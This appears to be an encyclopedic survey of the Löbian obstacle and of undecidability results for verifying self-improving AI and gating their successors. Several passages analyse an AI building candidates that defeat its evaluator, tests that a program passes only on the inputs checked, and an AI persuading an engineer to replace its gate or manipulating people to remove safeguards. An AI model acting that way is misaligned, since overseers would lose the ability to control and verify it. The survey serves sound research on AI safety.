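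Each step down also reduces what the system can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, it can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. The successors in such a chain might search for proofs faster and faster, but there would be fewer theorems for them to find.

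### Too much self-trust

Giving the agent the missing axiom, "whatever this theory proves is true", would make its theory inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that includes this axiom about itself proves every statement, so a gate that used it could accept any successor.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is to press a button, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, it will next either press the button or find a proof that it will press the button later. Since it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that it will press the button either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every step, so it never presses the button.

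The reasoning does not depend on the details of formal logic, only on enough trust in the agent's later reasoning. An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is as good as pressing the button, so it presses the button. Any solution to the obstacle must let the agent approve good successors without bringing the paradox back.

### Constructions within logic

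Suppose each theory in an endless series U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on has the axiom that whatever the next one proves is true. No theory has an axiom about itself, and an agent using any of them can approve a successor that uses the next. But the theories differ only in their numbering, so U₀ can show that any proof in U₀ becomes a proof in U₁ when every index goes up by one. U₀ can therefore prove its own reliability, which makes it inconsistent.

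Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition to each axiom. In one version, Uₙ has the axiom that whatever the next theory proves is true, provided that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. Uₙ can prove this condition directly for any particular n. But if U₀ is based on Peano arithmetic, it can't prove the condition for every n, so it can't shift all its proofs up by one. The chain of successors can continue forever, and every theory in it is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic.

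However, adding the axiom that every number meets the condition would make U₀ inconsistent, so U₀ proves that some number fails the condition. An agent using U₀ would therefore believe that ZF is inconsistent, which mathematicians generally think is false.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed a single theory that includes an unknown whole number, κ. One of its axioms is that if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The agent aims for actions that are safe for κ steps. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that it is safe for at least κ − 1 steps, which is enough to approve the successor. Outside observers know that κ can be as large as they like, so the chain is safe for any number of steps they choose. But κ corresponds to nothing in the agent's world, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent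 to believe this theory.

In 2013 Fallenstein found a less peculiar series of theories. Each proves only truths, and each can prove that the next is right whenever it proves that some condition holds for every number, as long as a computer can check the condition for any particular number. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time *l*, the AI does not destroy the world", which should hold for every *l*. The requirement that the water in the tank always stay between 1 and 9 metres also has this form.

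The requirement that the agent eventually press the button does not have this form, because no finite delay proves that the agent will never press it. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to handle some goals about rewards by giving later rewards less weight. The comparison between two plans' total rewards can then be written as a statement of the permitted form, and the agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. This construction seems the most useful of the logical ones for safety, since many safety requirements are that something bad never happens.

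### Weaver's notion of assertibility

Weaver proposed that agents use "assertibility", a weaker notion than truth. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow an agent to infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that either a statement or its negation must hold. With these restrictions, a theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without becoming inconsistent.

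He then changes the rule for acting so that if a proof of A permits an action, a proof that A is assertible permits it too. The machine can now act on its assistant's report, since a statement with a proof is assertible.

A simpler change would let the machine act if it proved either A or "T proves A". It would still not be permitted to act if it proved "either A is true or T proves A" without being able to prove either part. In Weaver's system, each part implies that A is assertible, so proving the combined statement is enough for the machine to act.

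The machine may also be able to prove that T proves A(n) for every number n, but not that A(n) is true for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always infer the second statement from the first, and Weaver showed that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T. T can prove that it proves A(n) for every n by considering two cases. If n does not encode such a proof, T can verify this by direct calculation. If n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. Inferring that A(n) is true for every n would therefore let T prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. Weaver's system allows only the weaker conclusion that "A(n) for every n" is assertible, which is enough to permit the action.

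Approving a successor that acts by itself is harder, because the agent must endorse all of the successor's future judgements in advance. Weaver gives each agent its own standard. The first agent acts only if it has proved that the action makes success assertible to κ₁ levels ("it is assertible that it is assertible that..."). The second agent uses κ₂ levels, one fewer than κ₁, and so on forever. A sequence of ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so these must be nonstandard numbers. Weaver thought the problem as posed probably had no standard solution. His agents also never prove that their actions will succeed, only that success is assertible to some unspecified number of levels.

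He also suggested the simpler option of letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code.

### Other attempts to avoid Löb's theorem

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents with true knowledge, consistent beliefs and strong evidence for what they believe, who do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in this logic, which lacks something the proof requires. The logic may describe human reasoning well, but the steps in the proof above are facts about proofs in any theory that includes arithmetic. If a gate accepts only proofs in such a theory, Löb's theorem still limits what the agent can get past it, whatever logic describes the agent's other beliefs.

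Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the problem either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length. It also shows that the theorem can help programs cooperate. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the other will cooperate with it. If the limit is large enough, two FairBots both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This happens for much the same reason that Löb's theorem holds.

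In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a limited form of self-trust into HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. Their method lets a user infer φ from "φ has a proof" by assuming an additional axiom that certain very large infinite sets exist. This axiom makes it possible to describe, within HOL4's logic, a structure in which all the logic's theorems are true. With an infinite series of such axioms, they could also support a technique similar to the κ construction. The work turned part of the theory into usable software, but users have to accept stronger axioms than the ones the method shows to be reliable.

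### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that reasons with probabilities can act on strong evidence without waiting for a proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent could have consistent and nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities.

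The word "nearly" is needed to keep the agent's beliefs consistent. Let G be the sentence "the agent gives G a probability below 1". If the agent did give G a probability below 1, then under the scheme it would be certain that it did, and so it would be certain of G, which is a contradiction. It must therefore give G a probability of exactly 1. It then wrongly believes that its probability for G is below 1, but by less than any margin anyone can name.

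This does not solve the problem of successors. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. The scheme also requires more computation than any real machine could perform.

Demski and colleagues use a different idea of trust, in which an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. Some decision rules fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

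Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, and under the most popular decision theories the agent should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does what it would have committed to in advance, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

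Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Under this assumption, the agent can get the same outcomes as any self-modifying policy by behaving the same way without modifying itself. But this agent plans all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later version of itself that has worked out more than it has.

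Demski and colleagues prove a similar result for a UDT agent that chooses one action at a time, but they need stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Like the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues described, such an agent may still be indifferent to modifying itself.

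To make the results more realistic, Demski and colleagues want to use logical induction, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The usual argument for following the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise offer you a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. Ruling out every such set of bets is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knew all the consequences of your beliefs could exploit you just because you hadn't worked them out, so logical induction requires only that you not be easy to exploit.

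A logical inductor's beliefs, including those about itself, become sensible over time, but its early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), which relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start. An earlier attempt to combine logical induction with UDT did not produce a tiling theorem.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, considers an agent that learns the value of its choices from experience. Under certain conditions, the average advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks towards zero. The average can approach zero even if the agent still occasionally wants to modify itself, and one bad modification could corrupt its goal.

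### Simulation in place of proof

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask what a system needs to keep improving itself. They start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They use it to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies its code accordingly.

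They conjecture that a system can sustain this process only if its first version already has this ability, which they call introspection. In their view, today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", which is not enough. They place introspection above simple self-copying but below the complete self-proof that Löb's theorem rules out. The program avoids this obstacle because it works with a limited model of itself and does not try to prove that all its reasoning is reliable.

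But this does not make its successors trustworthy. Like a test, a limited simulation covers only the situations included in it. If the program required a proof before each modification, as in the version that Zhang and colleagues show is equivalent to the Gödel machine, the obstacle would return. They also prove that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any program, including an unfriendly one.

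### Whether the obstacle matters for real AI

Yudkowsky acknowledged that a realistic AI would work very differently from the agents in his paper with Herreshoff. In his post announcing the paper, he compared their work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. It is far from a practical chess program, but someone who couldn't give that description would be too confused about chess to write a practical program. He thought the same might be true of self-modifying AI.

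One commenter replied that there were so many possible models of AI that work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. He suggested that one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky answered that researchers can see exactly what a formal model can't do, even if the model is wrong. The procrastination paradox gives him some support, because researchers found it first in a model based on proofs and then in one based on probabilities. But the self-improving systems that Zhang and colleagues review rely on tests and statistical estimates instead of proofs. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop these systems, because they never attempt the proofs it rules out.

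*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistics, because such proofs assume probabilities about the environment. It accepts that proofs in pure mathematics do not have this weakness. The objection therefore applies mainly to proofs about what the AI will do to the world, and much less to proofs about its own code, which are the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

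### What an outside verifier can prove

The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about a successor that uses the same theory. It does not apply in the same way to people who want to verify the whole chain from outside.

Suppose that every version follows two rules. It takes an ordinary action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it installs a successor only if it has a proof in T that the successor follows the same two rules. An outside verifier can prove by induction that every ordinary action in the chain will have a proof in T:

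- The first version follows the rules, as the verifier can establish from its code.
- If some version follows the rules, it has a proof that its successor does too. The verifier accepts that what T proves is true, so the successor does follow them.

The verifier then uses the same belief about T again to conclude that every ordinary action is safe. In the table's terms, the verifier uses T₁ while every agent in the chain uses T₀. One extra axiom is enough for a million successors, whereas the agents in the table needed a stronger starting theory for each successor added.

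Accepting this axiom requires the verifier to assume very little that is new, because anyone willing to let the first version act on proofs in T already believes those proofs are reliable. The agent can't adopt the same belief and pass it on, because its theory would then be T₁, and it would need T₂ to endorse a successor that also used T₁.

The obstacle therefore limits the agent's own reasons for building successors much more than it limits verification by other people. But the verifier's proof works only because the designers changed the rule for installing successors. The original rule required the agent to prove that the successor's actions would be safe, which it could not have done even for the first rewrite. Under the new rule, the agent only has to prove that the successor follows the rules, and it can do this without being able to prove that following them is safe.

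The new rule faces two main objections. One is that it restricts self-improvement, because every successor must keep using T. The AI can never adopt a stronger theory, even if people would consider it an improvement, though this may be a small loss if T is ZFC. The more serious objection is that the rules assume a certain kind of agent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving AI might spread itself over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. It would then be unclear what it means to follow the same rules.

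The other objection is that the agent keeps the rules only because its designers imposed them. Demski and colleagues argue that a highly capable AI must also have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by modifying itself or by manipulating people. An agent that can't prove its rules are safe may see them as an arbitrary limit on its choice of successors. The agent's motives matter unless every way it can affect the world goes through the gate. For example, it might persuade an engineer to replace the gate. The verifier's induction would then fail, because the next version may not follow the rules.

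Demski and colleagues treat people's trust in an AI as a separate problem from an AI's trust in its successors. The first problem is whether people would have reason to wish the AI were different. This is a question of validation, which the verifier's proof does not settle.

The gate also has to establish that a proposed successor follows the rules. This is easy if the successor contains an exact copy of the old gate and cannot bypass it. It is harder if the successor has a redesigned gate, because the old gate must then determine what the new code will do.

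## The case that no general verifier can exist

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. One such question is what a new piece of code will do, and a gate has to answer it whenever an AI proposes a redesigned successor. Several researchers have concluded that nobody can verify the safety of a self-improving AI. Their theorems mostly concern an algorithm that must judge every possible program, so their conclusion depends largely on whether a self-improving AI needs such an algorithm.

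### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program gives the answer only if it finishes, because a program that is still running after a year might finish the next day.

Suppose an algorithm could always correctly determine whether a program will finish. A programmer could then write a program that runs this algorithm on its own code, loops forever if the answer is that it will finish, and stops at once if the answer is that it will run forever. The algorithm is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

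In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. A semantic property, such as never outputting a forbidden command, depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

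Suppose a gate could decide whether any given controller, running the pump without a governor, would keep the water in the tank between 1 and 9 metres forever. For any program A, we can write a controller that leaves the pump off while it runs A in the background, then raises the water until the tank overflows if A ever finishes. This controller is safe exactly when A runs forever, so the gate could solve the halting problem.

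In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar construction, with harm to people in place of an overflowing tank, to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. Rice's theorem covers only the function a program computes from inputs to outputs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem to a program's observable behaviour, including what it publishes while it runs.

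It is easier to show that a program is unsafe than that it is safe. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) defines a safe program as one that commits no violation on any input at any step. A single violation is therefore enough to show that a program is unsafe, and running an unsafe program on the right input for long enough will reveal one. But showing that a program will never commit a violation requires a proof, because no amount of running it can rule one out.

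### Jilk's theorem about agents

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) applied Rice's theorem to agents that act in a world. His agent repeatedly takes an action and then perceives something. Its history is the list of its actions and perceptions so far, and its policy determines the next action from that history. A rule of conduct is a set of permitted histories. For the tank, a history is a series of pump actions and level readings, and the rule permits it if every reading is between 1 and 9 metres.

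Jilk considered only rules that forbid something and that an agent can always follow. To be followable, a rule must permit the empty history, before the agent has done anything, and every permitted history must leave the agent some way to continue within the rule. The tank's rule would fail the second of these conditions if a leak drained 2 metres per step, because the pump can add only 1. Jilk proved that for any rule that meets these requirements, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether an agent using that policy would always obey the rule.

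The proof shows that some policies obey the rule and others don't, so that Rice's theorem applies. An obedient policy exists because there is always a permitted action to choose. To find a disobedient policy, take any forbidden history and trace it back to the last point at which it was still permitted. A policy that takes the forbidden step from there breaks the rule. (Strictly, the proof needs an action that stays within the rule whatever the agent perceives next, which is slightly more than Jilk's definition guarantees.)

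Jilk called the result unsurprising and granted that it doesn't rule out a proof by hand about a particular agent. He worried more about the work involved, because developers would need a new proof every time they changed the code, and if the agent learned, the proof would have to cover every history it might learn from. He also questioned Yudkowsky's comparison with chip design. Engineers can settle a chip's specification early because people have built chips before, but the specification of a general AI will keep changing while people work out how to build one.

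He thought a governor would be much less work because it can stay the same while the agent's code changes. But the governor needs an algorithm that can tell permitted histories from forbidden ones, and there may be no such algorithm for a rule about creating successors. Such a rule should let an agent build a successor only if the successor will always obey the rule too. To enforce it, the governor would have to decide whether an arbitrary program always obeys the rule, which is undecidable.

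Jilk suggested that requiring every successor to use the same governor might avoid this. Each successor would then need the same inputs and outputs as the original, with the same meanings. He was also unsure whether an algorithm could recognise the actions that amount to installing a governor. Recognising them is easy if building a successor means copying a file, but much harder if it means sending hundreds of orders to suppliers and contractors.

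### Candidates that are good only if the gate rejects them

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, asked whether an automatic gate could accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their gate receives the current program, p, and a candidate, q, and must always reach a decision. They started with a simple measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it finishes on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts q only when q scores higher than p, and complete if it accepts q whenever q scores higher. Their Theorem 1 states that no gate is both.

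To prove this, let p be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a candidate program can obtain its own code. We can therefore build a candidate q that runs the gate on p and q, then outputs a value that makes the gate's decision wrong.

| Gate's decision on q | Output of q | Is q an improvement on p? | What is wrong with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | It is not sound |
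| Reject | 1 | Yes | It is not complete |

The proof works for any measure of quality that depends only on what programs do, as long as some achievable behaviour scores higher than another.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate that defeats the gate, which they see as the formal counterpart of an AI exploiting its evaluator. An AI that can predict what a reviewer will accept can design its proposals accordingly.

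The example does little harm to a sound gate, which rejects q and so misses one peculiar improvement but lets no bad successor through. Anyone can then confirm that q is an improvement by running it on input 0. Another gate could accept q, but a different candidate would defeat that gate.

An AI might not need to judge every candidate if it could reliably find one good one, but Theorem 2 rules out this easier task as well. Here a searcher receives the code of a program that generates a list of candidates. It must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise report that there is none. Moser and colleagues constructed a list with one special candidate at the top, followed by endless copies of the current program. The special candidate runs the searcher on this list:

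- If the searcher picks the special candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so it is not an improvement.
- If the searcher picks a copy of the current program or reports that there is no improvement, the special candidate outputs 1. The searcher has then missed the only improvement on the list.

The searcher can read all the code that generates the list, but this doesn't help because the candidate's behaviour depends on what the searcher concludes from that code.

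Proposition 1 deals with gates that use randomness. Suppose a gate tosses coins and decides correctly with probability at least two-thirds for every candidate. If it always reaches a decision, it tosses only a limited number of coins for each candidate, so an ordinary program can check every possible result. With three tosses there are eight results, and if the gate accepts in six of them, its probability of accepting is 75%. A program that accepted whenever this probability was at least 50% would always be right, but Theorem 1 shows that no such program exists, so no such gate can exist either.

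Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to find a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists. An AI that sees which of its proposals the gate accepts can also learn to predict the gate's decisions. The theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person, and they leave open whether people would do better. Moser and colleagues wrote versions of both theorems for the proof checker Lean, and also showed that strict limits on running time and the number of candidates can restore some guarantees.

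### What a gate that requires proofs must miss

A gate like the Gödel machine's is sound if its proof system proves only true statements, but Moser and colleagues point out that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements.

A computer can list everything the gate could ever accept by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but it can't list all real improvements. Suppose it could, and let q be a program that outputs 1. Then q is an improvement on a program p exactly when p does not output 1. To find out whether any given p outputs 1, the computer could run p while searching the list for the pair (p, q). Eventually either p would output 1 or the pair would appear. This would answer a question that Rice's theorem shows to be undecidable, so some real improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these, because otherwise the computer could complete the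 list by adding the missing ones.

In this example, the missing proofs concern the old program, because nobody can prove that q is better than p without proving that p will never output 1. If p obviously outputs 0, a record of the new program running and outputting 1 is enough to prove any improvement. With a safety requirement, the difficulty is in proving that the successor meets it. "The water stays in range forever" is a claim about infinitely many steps, and some controllers satisfy it even though the gate's proof system can't prove that they do.

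How much this limit matters depends on which improvements the gate misses. It might miss the controller that runs program A in the background, if A runs forever but nobody can prove it. An engineer who wanted a safe controller could leave A out. The theorem guarantees infinitely many missed improvements, but not that any would be useful or hard to replace. In practice, a gate would probably reject more good successors because their proofs were too long to find than because they had no proofs.

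### Whether safety can persist through self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm could tell in advance that a safe system will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He represents self-modification as a fixed procedure that turns any program into its successor, and makes three assumptions:

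- The successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor. (The proof works equally well if both count as safe.)
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

His theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether self-modification leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status, rather than to safety itself. The first assumption makes this property semantic, the second provides a program that has it, and the third provides one that lacks it.

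Gumbau Mezquita goes much further, arguing that even if people know the current version of a system is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing. Such a system is no longer general in his sense, so only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety.

This doesn't follow from the theorem, as one of his own examples shows. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and self-modification deletes its answers for every input except 0, so all successors are unsafe. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can correctly predict that the next one won't be. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with.

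For some other kinds of self-modification, his conclusion is correct. Suppose a program counts as safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and its successor responds to input 0 as the current program would respond to input 1. The successor is then safe only if the current program outputs 1 on input 1. That doesn't follow from the current program being safe, and no algorithm can determine it for every program. So whether anyone can certify lasting safety depends on how the system modifies itself.

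The pump with a fixed governor is a counterexample to the broad conclusion. Its controller can rewrite itself forever without settling into one behavior, yet the proof by induction covers every version in advance. The theorem doesn't apply because its third assumption is false here. As long as the governor stays in place, no rewrite turns a safe version into an unsafe one.

Gumbau Mezquita anticipates this kind of answer. He accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but says that the restriction removes some of the system's capacity for self-improvement. On his account, the pump has kept its certificate because it is less general.

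Whether that is true depends on what "generality" means. If a general system is one that can rewrite every part of itself, including its safeguards, then the pump is not general. But then the conclusion is close to a truism, because a system that can turn itself into anything can turn itself into something unsafe. If a general system is one that can solve a wide range of problems, the pump's governor doesn't prevent generality, because it blocks only certain actions and the controller can be any program. How much those restrictions reduce a system's usefulness depends on the rule, and nobody has a rule for friendliness as simple as the one for the tank.

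Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI supervise the first. He argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that modifies itself, and would therefore need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The tank's governor avoids this regress because it checks actions instead of programs.

Another of his results concerns verifiers that test a system on a limited set of inputs and approve it if it behaves well on them. For any such verifier, he constructs a series of programs that behave well on the inputs it checks and badly on all others. The verifier approves every program in the series, although all of them are unsafe. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but not against relying on proofs, which cover every input.

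### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) call an AI aligned if its outputs always satisfy a given standard. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and propose building only AIs that are certain to halt. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input. If the input is L bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and check each output with a "judge", a program that decides whether it is acceptable.

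This makes the question decidable but usually impractical to answer. Testing every possible 300-bit input would take about 2 × 10^90 runs. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge while the AI is in use and replace any output it rejects with one known to be acceptable.

The guarantee can fail if a system contains a loop. A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs another limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

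Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could take any whole number n as input, run program A for n steps, and output a forbidden command only if A has finished by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs the forbidden command means deciding whether A ever finishes. The exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe needs a limit on input length as well as guaranteed halting.

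Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a similar result for robots that complete each cycle of sensing and acting within a fixed time but run forever. Such a robot can run program A in the background, a few steps per cycle, and start misbehaving if A finishes. So no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it will always act ethically. The result assumes that the robot is as powerful as an idealised computer with unlimited memory, or has access to an external one.

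Wiedermann and van Leeuwen concluded that this rules out "ethical governors", which are meant to stop robots from acting unethically while they run. But a governor doesn't need to predict a robot's behaviour from its program, because it can check each action when the robot proposes it. The tank's governor would block an attempt to overfill the tank even if the controller had been secretly waiting for A to finish. As Jilk recognised, the governor needs a rule that an algorithm can check and a permitted action to fall back on. An ethical rule might fail either condition, but the theorem about robots doesn't show that it must.

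Gumbau Mezquita argues against Melo and colleagues using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns first-order logic, a standard formal language for describing objects and their relations. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. He showed how to convert any program into a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts, because a finite structure can represent an entire run that ends.

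Gumbau Mezquita argues that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. A verifier can in principle check any one finite machine exhaustively, but a self-modifying AI might turn itself into any of infinitely many finite machines. A lasting guarantee would have to cover all of them, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a guarantee holds. Even a single finite machine may be too large to check in practice. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10^44, so an algorithm could in theory find the best move in each, but no computer could ever work through them all.

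The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem requires the machine's size to be unlimited. If the AI has a fixed memory limit, it can become only finitely many different machines, and the question is decidable again. Melo and colleagues can therefore escape undecidability by limiting memory as well as running time, but checking every case would still be impractical.

A proof avoids that work. The proof for the tank, for example, covers controllers of every size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can settle every statement about all finite structures, but people can still prove particular ones.

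### All programs or one program

The builder of an AI needs to verify only one program, not every possible program, and can choose which one. The LessWrong post *design implement and verify* describes a function that is supposed to add two numbers, *a* and *b*. The function first runs some other program for *a* steps, and if that program finishes, it subtracts 1 from the answer. It always adds correctly only if the other program never finishes, which may be impossible to find out. Someone who wanted a calculator would instead write a function that just adds, which would be easy to prove correct.

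*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* makes the same point with a comparison to mathematics. No algorithm can decide which statements have proofs, but mathematicians still prove theorems, and engineers have similarly proved particular programs correct. Moser and colleagues also describe their theorems as worst-case results that don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted systems. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with components proved to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. Every AI built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many of them, although many other aligned AIs can't be built this way.

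Majumdar (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from Rice's theorem. *The Relativity of AGI* uses a version of the theorem to argue that no procedure can soundly and completely certify that a system has general intelligence. It concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an AI certifying this about itself. But an AI with a sound but incomplete procedure could still improve itself, as long as it built only successors it could certify.

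The argument about choosing one program is weaker when an AI chooses it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that a superintelligent system would run programs that were likely to finish and help it solve its problems, not arbitrary ones. People could also carry out any program with a pencil and enough paper, but they have reasons for choosing what to work on.

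A program can be useful to the AI and still be hard for a gate to judge. A search for better successors may produce code that no person would write, and training already produces neural networks that nobody designed with proofs in mind. If the AI benefits when its proposals are accepted, the search may favour candidates that the gate misjudges. An AI under pressure to pass a gate has a reason to look for candidates like the contrived one in the proof of Theorem 1.

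A gate can deal with such candidates by rejecting everything without a proof. If the gate is sound, undecidability can cause it to reject good successors but not to accept bad ones. Jilk's objection about the amount of work still stands, and nobody knows whether an AI restricted to designs it can prove acceptable could compete with one that trains a larger network and tests it.

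## The case for narrower guarantees on restricted systems

The impossibility theorems apply to a gate that must evaluate any program by everything it might ever do. Developers can avoid them by restricting the system or by claiming less about it. They can limit how long the gate runs each candidate, require every successor to keep some fixed part, or work with a kind of program whose requirement is easy to state. They can also leave the AI unverified and prove properties of the machinery around it. These approaches all make useful theorems provable, but people disagree about how much of the original hope they can fulfill.

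### Testing each candidate for a limited time

A gate can check whether a program finishes and outputs 1 within T steps by running it for T steps, although no gate can always determine whether a program will ever do so. Moser and colleagues base a positive result, their Theorem 3, on this observation.

The theorem needs three limits: T steps for running each program, a maximum of B candidates, and a limit on how long the AI may take to generate each candidate. Without the third limit, the gate could wait forever for a candidate. The gate runs the current program for T steps and records its score. It then goes through the B candidates, skips any that take too long to generate, runs each of the others for T steps, and returns the first one that scores higher than the current program. If none does, it reports that there is no improvement. The gate always finishes, any candidate it returns is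 an improvement within T steps, and it finds such a candidate whenever the AI generates one in time among the B candidates. The limits can vary from program to program, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

The self-referential candidate that defeated every gate in the earlier theorems does not defeat this one. It runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate decides. But this gate decides only after running the candidate for up to T steps. To finish in time, the candidate would have to simulate its own entire run, and do some further work, in fewer steps than the run itself takes. It therefore runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

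The drawback of the time limit is that a program that would give the right answer at step T + 1 counts as a failure. This matters because a self-improving AI goes through the gate many times. In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. Suppose there are six tasks. The measured score is the number of tasks the program solves within the time limit, and the true score is the number it solves at all.

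| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly to count | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates speeds up one task and breaks another. The broken task was already too slow to count toward the measured score, so breaking it doesn't affect the score. A gate that is sound and complete for that score accepts all three updates, and the AI ends up able to do half of what it could do at the start, without any attempt to deceive the gate.

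Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss once the limit exceeded the delay on the slow tasks. Developers would have to keep old versions for comparison, since a score of 3 shows a loss only when compared with the original's 6. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall if the AI adapts its proposals to the schedule of longer tests.

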